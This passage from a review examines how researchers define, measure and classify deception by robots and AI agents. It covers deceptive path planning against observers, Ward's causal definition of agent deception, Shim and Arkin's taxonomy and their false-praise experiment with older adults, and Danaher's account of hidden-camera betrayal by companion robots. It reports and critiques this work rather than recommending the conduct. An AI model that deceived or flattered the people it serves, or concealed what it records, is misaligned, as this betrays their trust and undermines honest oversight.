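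Masters and Sardina's planner needs a map with known distances. In reinforcement learning, an agent can instead learn its behaviour by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its reward function sets the reward for each action and so serves as its goal. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* defines the problem as earning the true reward while making it hard for an observer to tell which of several candidate reward functions is real.

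One way to combine the two aims is

L = (1 − ω) · r + ω · d

where r is the ordinary reward, d measures how well the action deceives, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of deceiving. This is a case of what Melkior Ornik and Ufuk Topcu called a belief-induced reward in 2018, one that depends on what an observer believes. But calculating d requires a model of the observer, who might be naive, suspicious or somewhere in between, and the designer will rarely know which.

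The researchers therefore used only what the agent has already learned, its Q-values. A Q-value, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. For each candidate reward function i, the agent adds up how far its observed actions fell short of the best available ones:

Δᵢ = Σ [Qᵢ(s, a) − max Qᵢ(s, a′)]

The probability that an observer assigns to candidate i is then proportional to exp(Δᵢ) times the candidate's prior probability. If each metre travelled reduces the reward by one unit, Δᵢ is minus the extra path length, and the worked example gives 86 percent again. In practice the formula is a model of the observer, since it assumes someone who knows the candidate goals and expects efficient behaviour, although the researchers describe the method as having no explicit observer model.

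The agent then makes whichever move toward its goal leaves the observer most uncertain, like the Paris driver in the paper's example. (As printed, the rule picks the move that leaves the observer least uncertain, which must be a mistake.) In the worked example, the agent would drive up the middle. It could not go all the way to the false goal, because after 1.4 m in that direction it would be moving away from the true one.

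The 69 people who tested the method knew the agent might be deceiving them. They still identified the true destination less reliably than with an honest agent, though this became easier as the route went on. A second method, which mixes honest actions with irrational-looking ones, hid the goal better but earned less reward.

### Intention and false belief in a causal game

A robot that swings left to avoid a pillar misleads an observer exactly as much as one that swings left on purpose, and none of the measures above can tell them apart. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition in 2023 that can. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. The definition uses a structural causal game, a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs with arrows for what influences what. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition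 φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false; and
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition describes belief and intention in terms of behaviour, so it also applies to machines. T believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true and would have acted differently had it observed φ to be false. S intends an outcome if that outcome is a sufficient reason for choosing its policy over some alternative, meaning that S would be willing to choose the alternative if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

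Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which benefits the opponent only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. They analyse a pair of policies in which the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only if the signaller retreats.

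When the signaller is weak, the opponent acts as though it had seen a strong one, so the opponent has a false belief. The signaller intends to prevent the attack, because a weak signaller would retreat and collect the extra point if the opponent were certain not to attack. The signaller also meets the third condition, because it defends whatever its type and so, by the behavioural test, does not believe that it is strong. Sahbane and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but at this step they mistakenly write "weak" where the condition concerns "strong".

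The opponent in this game knows that every signaller defends, so it learns nothing from the defence and its estimate stays at 90 percent, which is correct. It is still wrong in one case out of ten. Ettinger and Jehiel assumed coarse reasoning to allow for deception in game theory, but under this definition deception can occur even when everyone reasons perfectly.

The definition requires someone to make a decision, so suppose the worked example includes a guard, who watches the robot's first 2 m and then runs to the more probable goal, on the left. The guard would have done the same after learning that the robot was going left, and the opposite after learning that it was not, so the guard falsely believes that it is going left. The robot does not share this belief, since it then steers for (3, 4). Its detour makes the journey 1.84 m longer. If the guard were certain to run left anyway, a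 robot that prefers shorter routes would drive straight to its goal, so the robot took the detour to influence the guard. The example therefore meets all three conditions of the definition.

Small changes to the example show how this definition differs from the others. If the robot swung left because of a pillar, it would take the same route whatever the guard did. The first condition would fail, so there would be no deception, even though the observer's estimate would still be 86 percent. If the robot drove up the middle and the guard tossed a coin, the guard would have no false belief, yet Masters and Sardina would count every step up to (0, 4) as deceptive. If nobody had a decision to make, the causal definition would not apply.

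Dragan's robot is a harder case because it lowers a probability that it calculates from its own model of an observer. If a real guard could not move from the left, the robot would still take the detour unless someone changed that model. On a strict reading, the intention to move the guard belongs to the designer who would rewrite the program, not to the robot. The causal definition counts a system as an agent only if it would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. This excludes a planner with a fixed model of the observer, though a robot that learns from its encounters could qualify.

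The conditions are hard to check in practice because an investigator needs to know what both sides would have done in situations that never occurred. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks them by trying every possible setting of a game. They acknowledge that this may be impossible for games much larger than their two examples.

### Observers who see part of the path, and observers who learn

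Armies have an interest in models with more realistic observers. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (2024), Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler, two of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, criticised existing methods for assuming that the agent has a complete view of its surroundings and a perfect model of them. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) extends the problem to teams of agents that replan as they go, but its adversary still watches passively and expects the shortest path. It also characterises deceptive paths by their deviation from the optimal one, although Masters and Sardina had already pointed out that an optimal path can be deceptive if it is also an optimal path to another goal.

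In a real operation, a robot may want its own side to understand where it is going while the enemy does not. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, give each observer a field of view and a motive between −1 (hostile) and 1 (friendly). A path's legibility to an observer is

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | route seen so far) · (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

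where T is the duration of the movement, so early clues count for more. Illegibility is 1 minus legibility. The planner looks for a path that is legible to friends and illegible to enemies.

In one simulation with a single hostile observer, a straight path had a legibility of 0.44, a path that feinted towards a decoy goal had 0.27, and a path around the observer's field of view had 0. By this measure, deception is perfect when the enemy never sees the robot and forms no belief about it. When a friend's field of view lay entirely within an enemy's, the planner had to compromise, and legibility to the friend fell from 0.43 to 0.39. All the tests were simulations without obstacles, and the observers were stationary, with fields of view and motives that the robot knew.

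*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that observers can learn, as Dragan's participants did. Its observer is a neural network trained on honest routes. The network receives roughly the first half of each route, predicts which of five goals the agent is heading for, and is then updated with the correct answer. The agent's reward for reaching its goal G is multiplied by 1 − P(G), so the reward is smaller when the observer assigns a higher probability to G.

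Over 400 simulated journeys, the ambiguity method from the 2021 work on private rewards began well but lost its effect because its routes hardly changed. An agent that adjusted its behaviour after each journey did adapt, but it always lagged behind the changing observer. Cao and colleagues added a second level of learning, which revises the starting point for those adjustments every two journeys, based on how the observer has been changing. Throughout the journeys, the observer assigned the lowest probability to the true goal of their agent, which took slightly longer routes. In another test, a simulated pirate chased the agent to whichever goal the observer rated most likely. The pirate caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the rate rose most slowly for Cao and colleagues' agent.

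Two features of the set-up limit its usefulness to a military planner. After each journey, the agent receives the observer's probabilities for all five goals, which no enemy would provide. Part of the training objective also rewards the agent for making the five goals look equally likely, which would give the true goal a probability of 20 percent. A convincing decoy could push that probability close to zero, but this part of the objective penalises the agent for making the observer confident in a wrong goal.

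### What each formalism takes as given

| Formalism | Observer | Belief | Intention | Benefit | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and colleagues | One; sees the whole path; expects efficiency | Probability of each goal | Not required | Not required | Low probability of the true goal; people's wrong guesses |
| Masters and Sardina | One; knows the map; suspects nothing | Goals ranked by cost difference | Not required | Not required | Magnitude, density and extent |
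| *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* | One; knows the candidate reward functions | Probability of each reward function | Not required | Agent must still earn its true reward | Observer's uncertainty; people's estimates |
| Ward's definition, in Sahbane and colleagues | An agent with a decision to make | How it would act on learning the truth | Required | Only through the payoffs that explain the choice | Yes or no |
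| Yammanuru and colleagues | Several; each sees part of the path | Probability of each goal, from the visible part | Not required | Not required | Legible to friends, illegible to enemies |
| Cao and colleagues | One; learns after every journey | A neural network's probabilities | Not required | Reward shrinks as the observer's guess improves | Low probability of the true goal over 400 journeys |

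Most of these formalisms reward deception without modeling who benefits from it in the world. In the worked example, the observer's estimate would be 86 percent whether the robot took the detour to avoid capture or to keep a birthday present secret from the observer. Bond and Robinson's definition separates the two cases because it requires a benefit to the communicator. To make that distinction, a planner would need a description of the people involved and what each could gain or lose.

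## What did the taxonomy of 2013 propose, and does it work?

In 2013, Shim and Arkin proposed sorting robot deceptions by who gains, whom the robot misleads and how. Their scheme gives most deceptive robots a short label. But two researchers can easily label the same robot differently, and some common deceptions have no label.

### What was missing in 2013

Shim and Arkin reviewed work on deception in psychology, biology and robotics, and argued that robotics still had no basic metrics or definitions of its own. Taken literally, this was wrong, since their laboratory already used Bond and Robinson's definition. Arkin called it a "working definition" in *The Ethics of Robotic Deception* in 2010 and acknowledged that there were many others. Around 1990, Zlotkin and Rosenschein had an exact test for lies by their negotiating agents. Metrics also existed, such as the one Mitri and colleagues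 used in 2009 for the information in a robot's light.

A narrower version of the claim is accurate. Robotics had no definition of its own that several laboratories shared. The definition it borrowed did not clearly cover robots that mislead people for their own good, which Shim wanted to build. Researchers also had no common measure for comparing how often a hiding robot escapes with how long a squirrel robot delays a thief.

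The taxonomy did not fill these gaps, because it presupposes a definition and measures nothing.

Other fields already had taxonomies of deception, such as Bell and Whaley's six tactics. Rowe and Rothstein, in *Two Taxonomies of Deception for Attacks on Information Systems*, apply two more to cyberwar, one from the military literature and one based on case theory in linguistics, which labels the roles in an action, such as who does it and with what instrument. These schemes classify deception by its method. Shim and Arkin also classify it by who is deceived and who benefits.

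### Three questions and eight cells

Each of the three dimensions has two options:

- The *interaction object* is human (H) or non-human (N), which covers both animals and other robots.
- The *interaction goal* is self-oriented (S) or other-oriented (O).
- The *interaction type* is physical (P) or behavioural (B). Physical deception works through the robot's body and needs little cognitive complexity. Behavioural deception works through mental representations and behaviour, and needs more.

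The combinations produce eight kinds of deception. By 2014 Shim and Arkin had assigned published robots to five of them. They gave the label H-S-P to a soft robot from Harvard that changes colour to match its surroundings, and H-S-B to a robot built by Terada and Ito that suddenly acted against people's expectations, which made them feel deceived. In the table, an asterisk marks an example that is not Shim and Arkin's.

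| Code | Mark, beneficiary, means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H-S-P | Human, robot, physical | Harvard's colour-changing robot |
| H-S-B | Human, robot, behavioural | Terada and Ito's robot |
| H-O-P | Human, mark, physical | Paro, the robot seal, if its fur deceives anyone* |
| H-O-B | Human, mark, behavioural | Therapy device that understates how hard a patient is pushing |
| N-S-P | Non-human, robot, physical | Harvard's robot, if a machine with a camera is looking for it* |
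| N-S-B | Non-human, robot, behavioural | Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot; the squirrel robot |
| N-O-P | Non-human, mark, physical | An imaginary robot shaped like a hen, to calm orphaned chicks* |
| N-O-B | Non-human, mark, behavioural | A robot sheepdog |

The first dimension is the most useful. The Harvard robot's label rightly changes with the observer, because a colour that fools a person may not fool a camera. But the non-human category is very broad. It includes both sheep, which can be frightened, and seeker robots, which can only miscalculate, so a trick's success on one is weak evidence that it would work on the other.

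Shim and Arkin used the taxonomy to argue that researchers had neglected deception that benefits the mark. They wrote in 2014 that most or all earlier research had concerned self-oriented deception, but they treated five of the 11 projects they discussed as helping the mark: the therapy device, the sheepdog, a robot that cheats at rock-paper-scissors, a deceptive game referee and a robot assistant for children. It would have been more accurate to say that few robots could decide for themselves when to deceive someone for that person's benefit.

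### Deceptions that benefit someone else

The robot sheepdog is a strange example of other-oriented deception. Shim and Arkin label it this way because the robot deceives the sheep to control the flock, but that mainly helps the shepherd, who is neither the deceiver nor the deceived. The cheating robot is also a doubtful example. Its opponents became more engaged, but it took wins from them within the game.

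Many deceptions benefit a third party. A robot in a shop might tell a customer that only one item is left so that the shop makes a sale. Esposito and colleagues point out that people often deceive to gain something for those close to them or to protect someone else's feelings. A robot that deceived someone for its owner's sake would fit neither option.

One of Shim and Arkin's own examples has the same problem. They list the Pygmalion effect, in which pupils do better when their teachers expect more of them, as a human example of other-oriented deception, and describe teachers deceptively raising expectations to motivate students. In Rosenthal and Jacobson's 1968 study, however, the researchers deceived the teachers by telling them that certain pupils, in fact picked at random, were about to make rapid progress. Any benefit went to the pupils, who had not been deceived.

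Other deceptions benefit several parties. Shim and Arkin also mention a fake bus stop outside a German nursing home, where patients with Alzheimer's disease go when they want to travel home. It keeps the patients safe and saves the staff from searching for them.

A list of everyone who gains and loses would handle these cases better than a choice between two beneficiaries. Recording the motive and the result separately would also help. DePaulo's distinction concerns motive, so false praise meant to help a patient is other-oriented even if it does the patient no good. Esposito and colleagues blur the distinction further by restating self-oriented deception as a false belief that results from "some motivation or emotion", without saying who benefits. Most other-oriented deception would also fit that description.

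### Body or behaviour

The third dimension is the least reliable because it combines the part of the robot that misleads with the complexity of the process behind it, and these do not always go together.

Shim and Arkin classed Floreano's foraging robots as behavioural, although a controller with 30 connections can hardly be said to have mental representations. They classed the Harvard robot as physical, although changing colour to suit its surroundings is a behaviour. The taxonomy puts these robots in different categories even though they mislead in much the same way, by altering their appearance. Floreano's robots glow blue, and the Harvard robot changes colour.

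Later writers have drawn the line between physical and behavioural deception in different places. *Knowledge Isn't Power* contrasts passive physical traits with active behaviour, which would make the Harvard robot behavioural. Esposito and colleagues call the two options "embodiment/physical" and "mental/behavioral". The robot arm built by Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa is hard to classify in those terms, because it misleads people through the movement of its body, which sounds physical, but plans that movement from a model of what an observer will infer, which sounds mental. Under the passive/active distinction in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, the arm is plainly behavioural.

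Two reviewers who counted physical deceptions in the same studies could therefore get different totals. It would help to record separately what misleads the mark, such as colour, movement, gesture or speech, and how complex the deception is. The biologists' four levels, from a misleading body to tactical deliberation, would give the complexity. Floreano's robots would rank low on that scale and Dragan's arm much higher, whatever part of the body each used.

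### Cells that a definition empties

How many of the taxonomy's cells can be filled depends on the definition of deception. Bond and Robinson's definition requires a benefit to the communicator, so the four other-oriented cells can hold only cases where the robot also gains. Wagner and Arkin's rule for when to deceive fits those cells no better, because it requires a conflict with the mark.

Other definitions of deception leave different cells of the taxonomy empty. If deception requires a false belief in a mind, a seeker robot cannot be deceived, and only animals remain in the non-human cells. If the robot must intend to mislead, most physical deception no longer counts, because features such as fur and paint don't involve any intention on the robot's part. Two researchers could therefore agree on all eight labels and still disagree about which of them apply to any real robot.

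Shim and Arkin could have resolved part of this by defining deception in terms of false belief, whether or not the deceiver benefits. Instead, they treated other-oriented deception as a separate category and looked for a new way to decide when a robot should use it.

### Motive, method and opportunity

In *Robot Deception*, Shim argues that robots should deceive people only in suitable interactions, chiefly to benefit the person deceived. The model based on this idea has three parts: motive (whether the situation warrants other-oriented deception), method (how to deceive), and opportunity (when to deceive).

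Shim and Arkin attribute this approach to deception research in criminology. Their source was *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (2013) by Adar, Tan and Teevan, who study computer systems and call their model "criminology-inspired". Detectives look for motive, method and opportunity in any suspect, whether the crime is fraud or burglary. These categories make a reasonable checklist for a designer, but they do not explain what deception is or why it works.

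Shim and Arkin developed the method part of the taxonomy first, in 2014, for NAO, a small humanoid robot. The robot starts with an honest action made up of a gesture, a facial expression and a distance from the person. It then alters each element by hiding what is real, which they call deception by omission, or by showing something false, which they call deception by commission.

If the honest gesture is to hold up three fingers, the robot can hide the real by making no gesture, or show the false by holding up one or two. If it would honestly point at an apple, it can point at an orange instead. If it would honestly stand 75 to 120 cm from the person, a distance for personal conversation, it can move closer or further away. The program combines the altered elements and discards combinations whose elements conflict, such as a sad gesture with a happy face.

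Emotional gestures come in opposite pairs, based on a chart by the psychologist Robert Plutchik. A robot that shows the false replaces its honest gesture with the opposite one. This works for a care robot giving false praise, which needs to show happiness instead of sadness. But the opposite of fear is anger, so a rescue robot whose honest reaction was fear would make an angry gesture, which would be unlikely to calm a victim. Hiding the real would work better because it gives a neutral gesture.

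A robot could use the same procedure to harm people as well as help them, for example by sending a lost hiker the wrong way. The benefit to the mark matters only when the robot selects an action from the list.

### Choosing a lie for a disaster victim

In 2015, Shim and Arkin designed the selection step for search and rescue. Human rescuers sometimes play down a victim's injuries to keep the person calm and cooperative, and a robot might need to do the same. Shim and Arkin chose case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one, because learning by trial and error would take too long in a disaster.

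Each stored case has three parts: the situation, the action and the benefit to the victim, expressed as a whole number that can be negative. The robot compares the present situation with each stored one by calculating

similarity = (w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where k is how well the two situations match on one feature, from 0 to 1, and w is the importance of that feature. An expert sets the weights.

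For example, suppose the robot records a victim's fear from 0 to 10 and whether the victim is trapped, with fear given twice the weight. The present victim and the victim in a stored case are both trapped, and their fear scores are 8 and 6. The match is 0.8 for fear and 1 for being trapped, so the similarity is (2 × 0.8 + 1) / 3, or about 0.87.

The robot takes a fixed number of the most similar cases and keeps those in which the action helped. It then picks one at random, with better odds for larger benefits. If one case has a benefit of 3 and another has a benefit of 1, it picks the first three times in four. If the action helped in none of the cases, the robot moves on to the next most similar group, and it takes the honest action only when it has run out of cases.

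This ordering makes honesty a last resort. The search has no minimum similarity, so the robot might deceive an unusual victim in a way that once helped someone in a very different situation. Rules written in advance can adapt the chosen action, but the procedure has no step for rejecting it. The printed algorithm also contradicts the description, which requires a case to have a positive benefit. The algorithm accepts a benefit of zero, so the robot can choose a deception that helped nobody over honesty.

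Timing is another difficulty because the robot judges an action by the change it perceives in the victim afterwards. It could record a reassuring lie as a success shortly before the victim learned the truth from a doctor. Shim and Arkin had already sorted human examples of other-oriented deception by how long the deception lasts and how much the victim gains. The taxonomy has no dimension for either, though both matter here.

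### False praise for 34 older people

In their 2016 experiment, Shim and Arkin tested whether other-oriented deception benefits people. They recruited 34 people aged 58 to 95 for tasks that resembled rehabilitation exercises and the daily routines of people with Parkinson's disease.

Participants sorted pills into weekly organisers while answering ten memory questions. For each question, they heard a recorded list of letters that stopped without warning, and had to name the third letter from the end. Everyone did the exercise twice, once with feedback from a NAO robot and once with feedback from a screen. The robot made a happy gesture for a right answer and a sad one for a wrong answer, and the screen turned green or red.

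Half the participants received honest feedback throughout. For the others, the robot or screen began to treat wrong answers as right once a participant had made more than two mistakes. The robot gave these participants an average of about two false responses each, and never more than three.

The researchers also deceived everyone about money, saying that payment would range from $5 to $15 depending on performance but paying everyone $15. The deception was meant to make performance seem to matter, which served the experiment. The taxonomy has no category for deception that mainly benefits research.

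When the robot gave the feedback, participants who received false praise answered 5.33 questions correctly on average, compared with 6.6 for those who received honest feedback. Shim and Arkin report no significant difference (p = 0.5), but with about 17 people per group and the spreads they report, a gap of this size should give a p-value of roughly 0.02 or lower. Unless one of the other figures is wrong, the people who received false praise did significantly worse. The overall average for robot feedback also looks wrong. With two equal groups, it should be about 6.0 correct answers, but the paper gives 6.41.

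The case for a benefit therefore depends on how participants rated the task. Those who received false praise reported less frustration (p = 0.044), less time pressure (p = 0.009) and less effort (p = 0.006). Ratings of mental demand, physical demand and performance did not differ significantly. Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple tests, would leave the time pressure and effort results significant across the six tests, but not the frustration result, which best supports the idea of comforting a patient.

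Shim and Arkin interpret the lower ratings for effort and time pressure as a possible sign that participants were more engaged. It is at least as likely that participants who thought they were doing well stopped trying so hard. That could be harmful in rehabilitation, where patients often need to make an effort to recover. The therapy device that understates a patient's force is instead meant to get the patient to push harder.

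Participants rated the robot's feedback as more helpful, trustworthy and interactive than the screen's, but they did not answer significantly more questions correctly with it (p = 0.51). These comparisons combine honest and false feedback, so they do not show whether a robot's false praise works better than a misleading green screen. The experiment also didn't test the case-based method, because the researchers chose the situation and fixed the rule for when to deceive.

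Shim and Arkin also asked participants what they thought of robot deception. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that a robot may hide or misrepresent information if this helps humans scored 3.24. The statement that a robot should always be honest scored 3.0. Acceptance rose slightly when the questions named a setting and specified that the deception was strictly for people's benefit. Shim and Arkin say the study confirmed all three of their hypotheses, including that such deception is acceptable, but the general ratings were close to neutral.

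Research on robot deception continued at Georgia Tech. *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You* (2024), a dissertation on robots that lie to benefit others, examines the aftermath of deception and how people deal with deceptive agents over time.

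## Why do later classifications disagree?

Shim and Arkin's taxonomy covers whom a robot misleads, how it does so and who benefits, but not what the deceived person gets wrong. A patient who receives false praise from a robot may wrongly believe that she answered correctly, which is a mistake about the world, and may also believe that the robot is happy for her, which is a mistake about the robot. Danaher based his classification in *Robot Betrayal* on this difference, and most of the later debate is about mistakes about the robot.

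### What the false signal is about

Danaher started from an account of deceptive speech by the robot ethicists Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell (2017), in which a speaker deceives by violating the shared expectations of a conversation to serve an ulterior motive. People usually expect the truth, but a friend who shows someone a poem may expect tact, so "you must have put a lot of work into it" is an acceptable reply.

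Danaher extends the idea to faces, gestures and movements. By his definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of such signals, usually because the signal is false or misleading, and when this serves an ulterior purpose of the robot or someone else. A false report from the delivery robot's broken sensor is not deception, because it serves nobody's purpose. The robot does not need beliefs or intentions to deceive. Danaher points out that robots may also deceive people about whether they have any.

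He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about:

- *External state deception* is about the world outside the robot. For example, a medical robot might mislead a patient about her health to tempt her into unnecessary treatment.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. For example, a robot might appear to look at someone although it cannot see.
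- *Hidden state deception* conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot does have. Danaher's example comes from *Averting Robot Eyes*, a 2017 law review article, in which a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording.

The names "superficial" and "hidden" are a little misleading, because they do not mean outer and inner. A robot that pretends to have a feeling commits superficial state deception, even though a feeling is an inner state, because the feeling is absent. A single signal can also belong to two kinds of deception. The happy gesture in Shim and Arkin's experiment gave a false report about the patient's answer and suggested a feeling that the robot did not have.

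Later summaries change these definitions. Esposito and colleagues describe superficial state deception as misrepresenting the robot's "immediate physical or surface states" and hidden state deception as concealing or misrepresenting its internal states. Under these definitions, a robot that falsely says it is glad commits hidden state deception, because gladness is an internal state. The change matters because Danaher mostly excuses superficial state deception and treats hidden state deception as the most serious kind.

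Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, also rely on Danaher, but their version of his definition requires only that a robot's signals create a misleading impression. This is close to the rough definition at the start of his article and omits his later requirement of an ulterior end. It also covers robots that seem to have feelings, most of which Danaher does not consider deceptive.

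### Feelings that a robot lacks

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, as Wang and colleagues summarise him, holds that a robot deceives when it suggests a mental or emotional capability that it does not possess. The designer's intentions make no difference under this definition. Sharkey and Sharkey do not require intention either, but they focus on the person being deceived. In their view, creating the illusion that robots have thoughts or subjective experiences is deceptive in itself, because robots have neither. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, objects to affectionate robots for much the same reason. In a line that Danaher quotes, she writes that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love".

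*Knowledge Isn't Power* adds a reason to doubt that being honest about the machine would solve the problem. It calls social robots "fundamentally deceptive" because they work by prompting people to respond as if to a living thing. When a robot holds someone's gaze, she feels that it is paying attention, although its software is only tracking a face. People react to faces and lifelike movement from infancy, so she may still feel this after someone explains the software to her, much as people grow attached to film characters they know are fictional.

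Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel (2018) use the same automatic reactions to argue the opposite, and they make the best case that familiar social cues need not deceive. According to Danaher, they argue that critics such as Turkle wrongly treat an emotional signal as a report on a private inner state, which is false if the state is missing. Damiano and Dumouchel think emotional signals help two parties coordinate their actions. A person responds to a smile at once, without first forming a theory about the mind behind it, so the smile can work even if she believes nothing false. In their words, "Applied anthropomorphism does not require any false beliefs."

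This is convincing about the first moment of an encounter but less so about what follows. Someone who automatically smiles back at a robot may later conclude that it missed her while she was away, which would be an ordinary false belief, whatever caused the smile.

Danaher defends such robots with a different argument, which he calls ethical behaviourism. Nobody has direct access to another's mind, so Danaher's partner has to judge his love for her by what he does. He argues that no other evidence should override behaviour in deciding how to treat someone. For example, some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like anyone else, and a brain scan would not justify dismissing their feelings as fake. So if a robot behaves in every respect as though it cares about someone, that person is justified in treating its care as genuine. Danaher presents this as a claim about evidence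 and takes no position on what minds ultimately are.

A robot's behaviour has to be consistent and reasonably complete to justify beliefs about what it can do or feel. Painted eyes do not justify the belief that a robot can see, and Danaher suggests checking whether its gaze follows people or whether it can describe their clothes. A robot that is sometimes affectionate and sometimes acts against its user's interests may be a false friend because its behaviour is inconsistent, not because it lacks an inner feeling.

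Many robots would do badly on this test. If a robot's only sign of affection is a recorded greeting, we have very little evidence that it cares. Danaher would call its affection incomplete, not deceptive, though he accepts that people jump to conclusions and that malicious designers can exploit this. The comparison with his partner is also weaker than it looks, because engineers can read a robot's program. If the greeting plays whenever a camera detects a face, they can explain it fully without mentioning gladness.

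These disagreements make the evidence hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of people with dementia who met social robots, but could not determine which features of the robots led to deception, partly because existing definitions made it difficult to tell when deception had occurred. They propose separating false beliefs from emotional engagement and from the tendency to see human traits in objects. Under this approach, a resident's enjoyment of stroking Paro does not show that the robot has deceived her.

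### When deception becomes betrayal

Danaher argues that hidden state deception can amount to betrayal, drawing on the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2017). Margalit distinguishes thin relations, such as a market exchange, from thick ones, such as friendship and family. Shared memories and a sense of belonging hold a thick relation together, and the people in it owe one another loyalty. Betrayal gives the person betrayed good reason to rethink what the relation meant. It typically involves a third party, as an affair does.

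Companies market some robots as companions and carers, and Danaher thinks people can form thick relations with them. A companion robot that secretly records its user for someone else does a special harm, because it first won her trust by acting as a friend. Secret recording by a robot barista might still be wrong, but it would not betray the customer, whose relation with the machine is thin.

Danaher's article concentrates on hidden state deception, but he allows that external state deception could also betray a user, for example when a robot companion keeps giving bad advice. He does not extend the argument to superficial state deception. He argues that if a robot's friendship were fake from the start, critics could not easily explain what is especially bad about its secret recording.

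That last step is doubtful. A swindler who pretends to love a woman to get her money betrays her, even though he never loved her. It is betrayal because she trusted him, and a person can trust a robot whether or not its friendship is genuine. Margalit's account seems to allow for this, since by Danaher's own summary, betrayers often use false signals to convince people that a relation is thick.

In *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021), Henrik Skaug Sætra also starts from the person deceived. He counts any action that misleads someone as deception, whether or not it was meant to. Like Esposito and colleagues, he holds people responsible for what robots do, and he compares a social robot to an advanced costume that its designer wears at a masquerade. In his view, deception is betrayal only if the person deceived expected the truth. For example, a market trader who names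 an inflated price doesn't betray buyers who expect to haggle.

According to Esposito and colleagues, Sætra replied to Danaher that superficial and hidden state deception are inherently connected, because people infer hidden states from superficial ones, and that both can be forms of betrayal. The first point does not undermine Danaher's definitions, because a robot can signal an ability it lacks without concealing one it has. Danaher also agrees that people infer inner states from outward signs, and his ethical behaviourism depends on it. The second point is stronger, because someone who learns that her companion robot's affection was a sales technique may have as much reason to rethink the relationship as someone who finds a hidden camera in the robot.

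Sætra draws his own distinction, based on how the deception affects the person deceived. In *full deception*, the person completely believes that a robot is something other than a machine, such as a human or an animal. In *partial deception*, she knows that it is a machine but subconsciously reacts as though it were alive. He compares this to a poster of a pair of eyes, which can reduce antisocial behaviour even though nobody thinks the poster is watching.

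The same robot can therefore deceive one person fully and another partially. This fits dementia care, where a resident may take Paro for a real seal while her visiting daughter merely finds herself talking to it. But the distinction leaves out an important case between the two, in which someone knows that a robot is a machine and still consciously believes that it has feelings.

Partial deception also conflicts with definitions that require a false belief. According to Wang and colleagues, Sorell and Draper recognise robotic deception only when a robot's design misleads people into believing it is a real human or animal, so their definition covers only what Sætra calls full deception.

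### Merging the schemes and grading the claims

Esposito and colleagues needed one scheme for their review, so they combined several. They first separate deception about the external world from deception about the robot's own state. Following Sætra, they put both superficial state and hidden state deception in the second group. They then apply Shim and Arkin's three dimensions and add Bell and Whaley's distinction between showing the false and hiding the real.

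If every combination is possible, these five two-way choices produce 32 kinds of deception. Sixteen of them concern human marks, the same as the number of studies in the review. This many categories can describe individual experiments in detail, but they leave few studies to compare within each one.

The merged scheme keeps more of Danaher's distinction than it seems to. Among deceptions about the robot's state, "showing the false" roughly covers a robot that displays a feeling it lacks, and "hiding the real" covers a robot that conceals a camera. The scheme omits his claim that one kind is much worse than the other.

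*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) takes another approach and grades systems by how human they claim to be. There are four levels:

- *Level 0*: The system claims neither humanlikeness nor agency. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner is an example, even if its owner gives it a name.
- *Level 1*: The system has humanlike features but reminds people that it is a machine.
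- *Level 2*: The system also claims agency, meaning goals of its own that it acts on independently. It may say "I" and does not correct people who read more into this.
- *Level 3*: The system claims selfhood, which includes emotions, desires and a lasting identity.

Babel and colleagues treat the levels as cumulative, so a system that claims selfhood also claims agency and humanlikeness. The level depends on what the system claims, not on what people attribute to it. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" moves directly from Level 0 to Level 3. If it adds that it was joking and that robots cannot love, it drops to Level 1.

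They think Level 1 should be the standard for most uses. Level 2 needs a strong reason, such as helping people exercise, and Level 3 might be acceptable in rare cases where a life is at stake. At every level, they want people to give informed consent through a conversation about the system's aims, methods and risks. This is in some tension with Level 3, because a conversation that makes clear that a robot has no feelings could weaken its later claim that it will miss someone.

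The framework is a preliminary draft, and its boundaries are not yet clear. Babel and colleagues place an exercise coach that says "I believe in you! Keep going!" at Level 2, although they list claiming beliefs as a feature of Level 3. They define deception as a deliberate act, but also say that anthropomorphic deception may be unintentional. They also use Bell and Whaley's terms differently from Esposito and colleagues. Babel and colleagues say that a claim of agency or selfhood *hides the truth* that machines cannot have either, whereas Esposito and colleagues class false statements as *showing the false*. The two teams would therefore give opposite labels to a robot's claim that it is glad.

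### Three older taxonomies on the same acts

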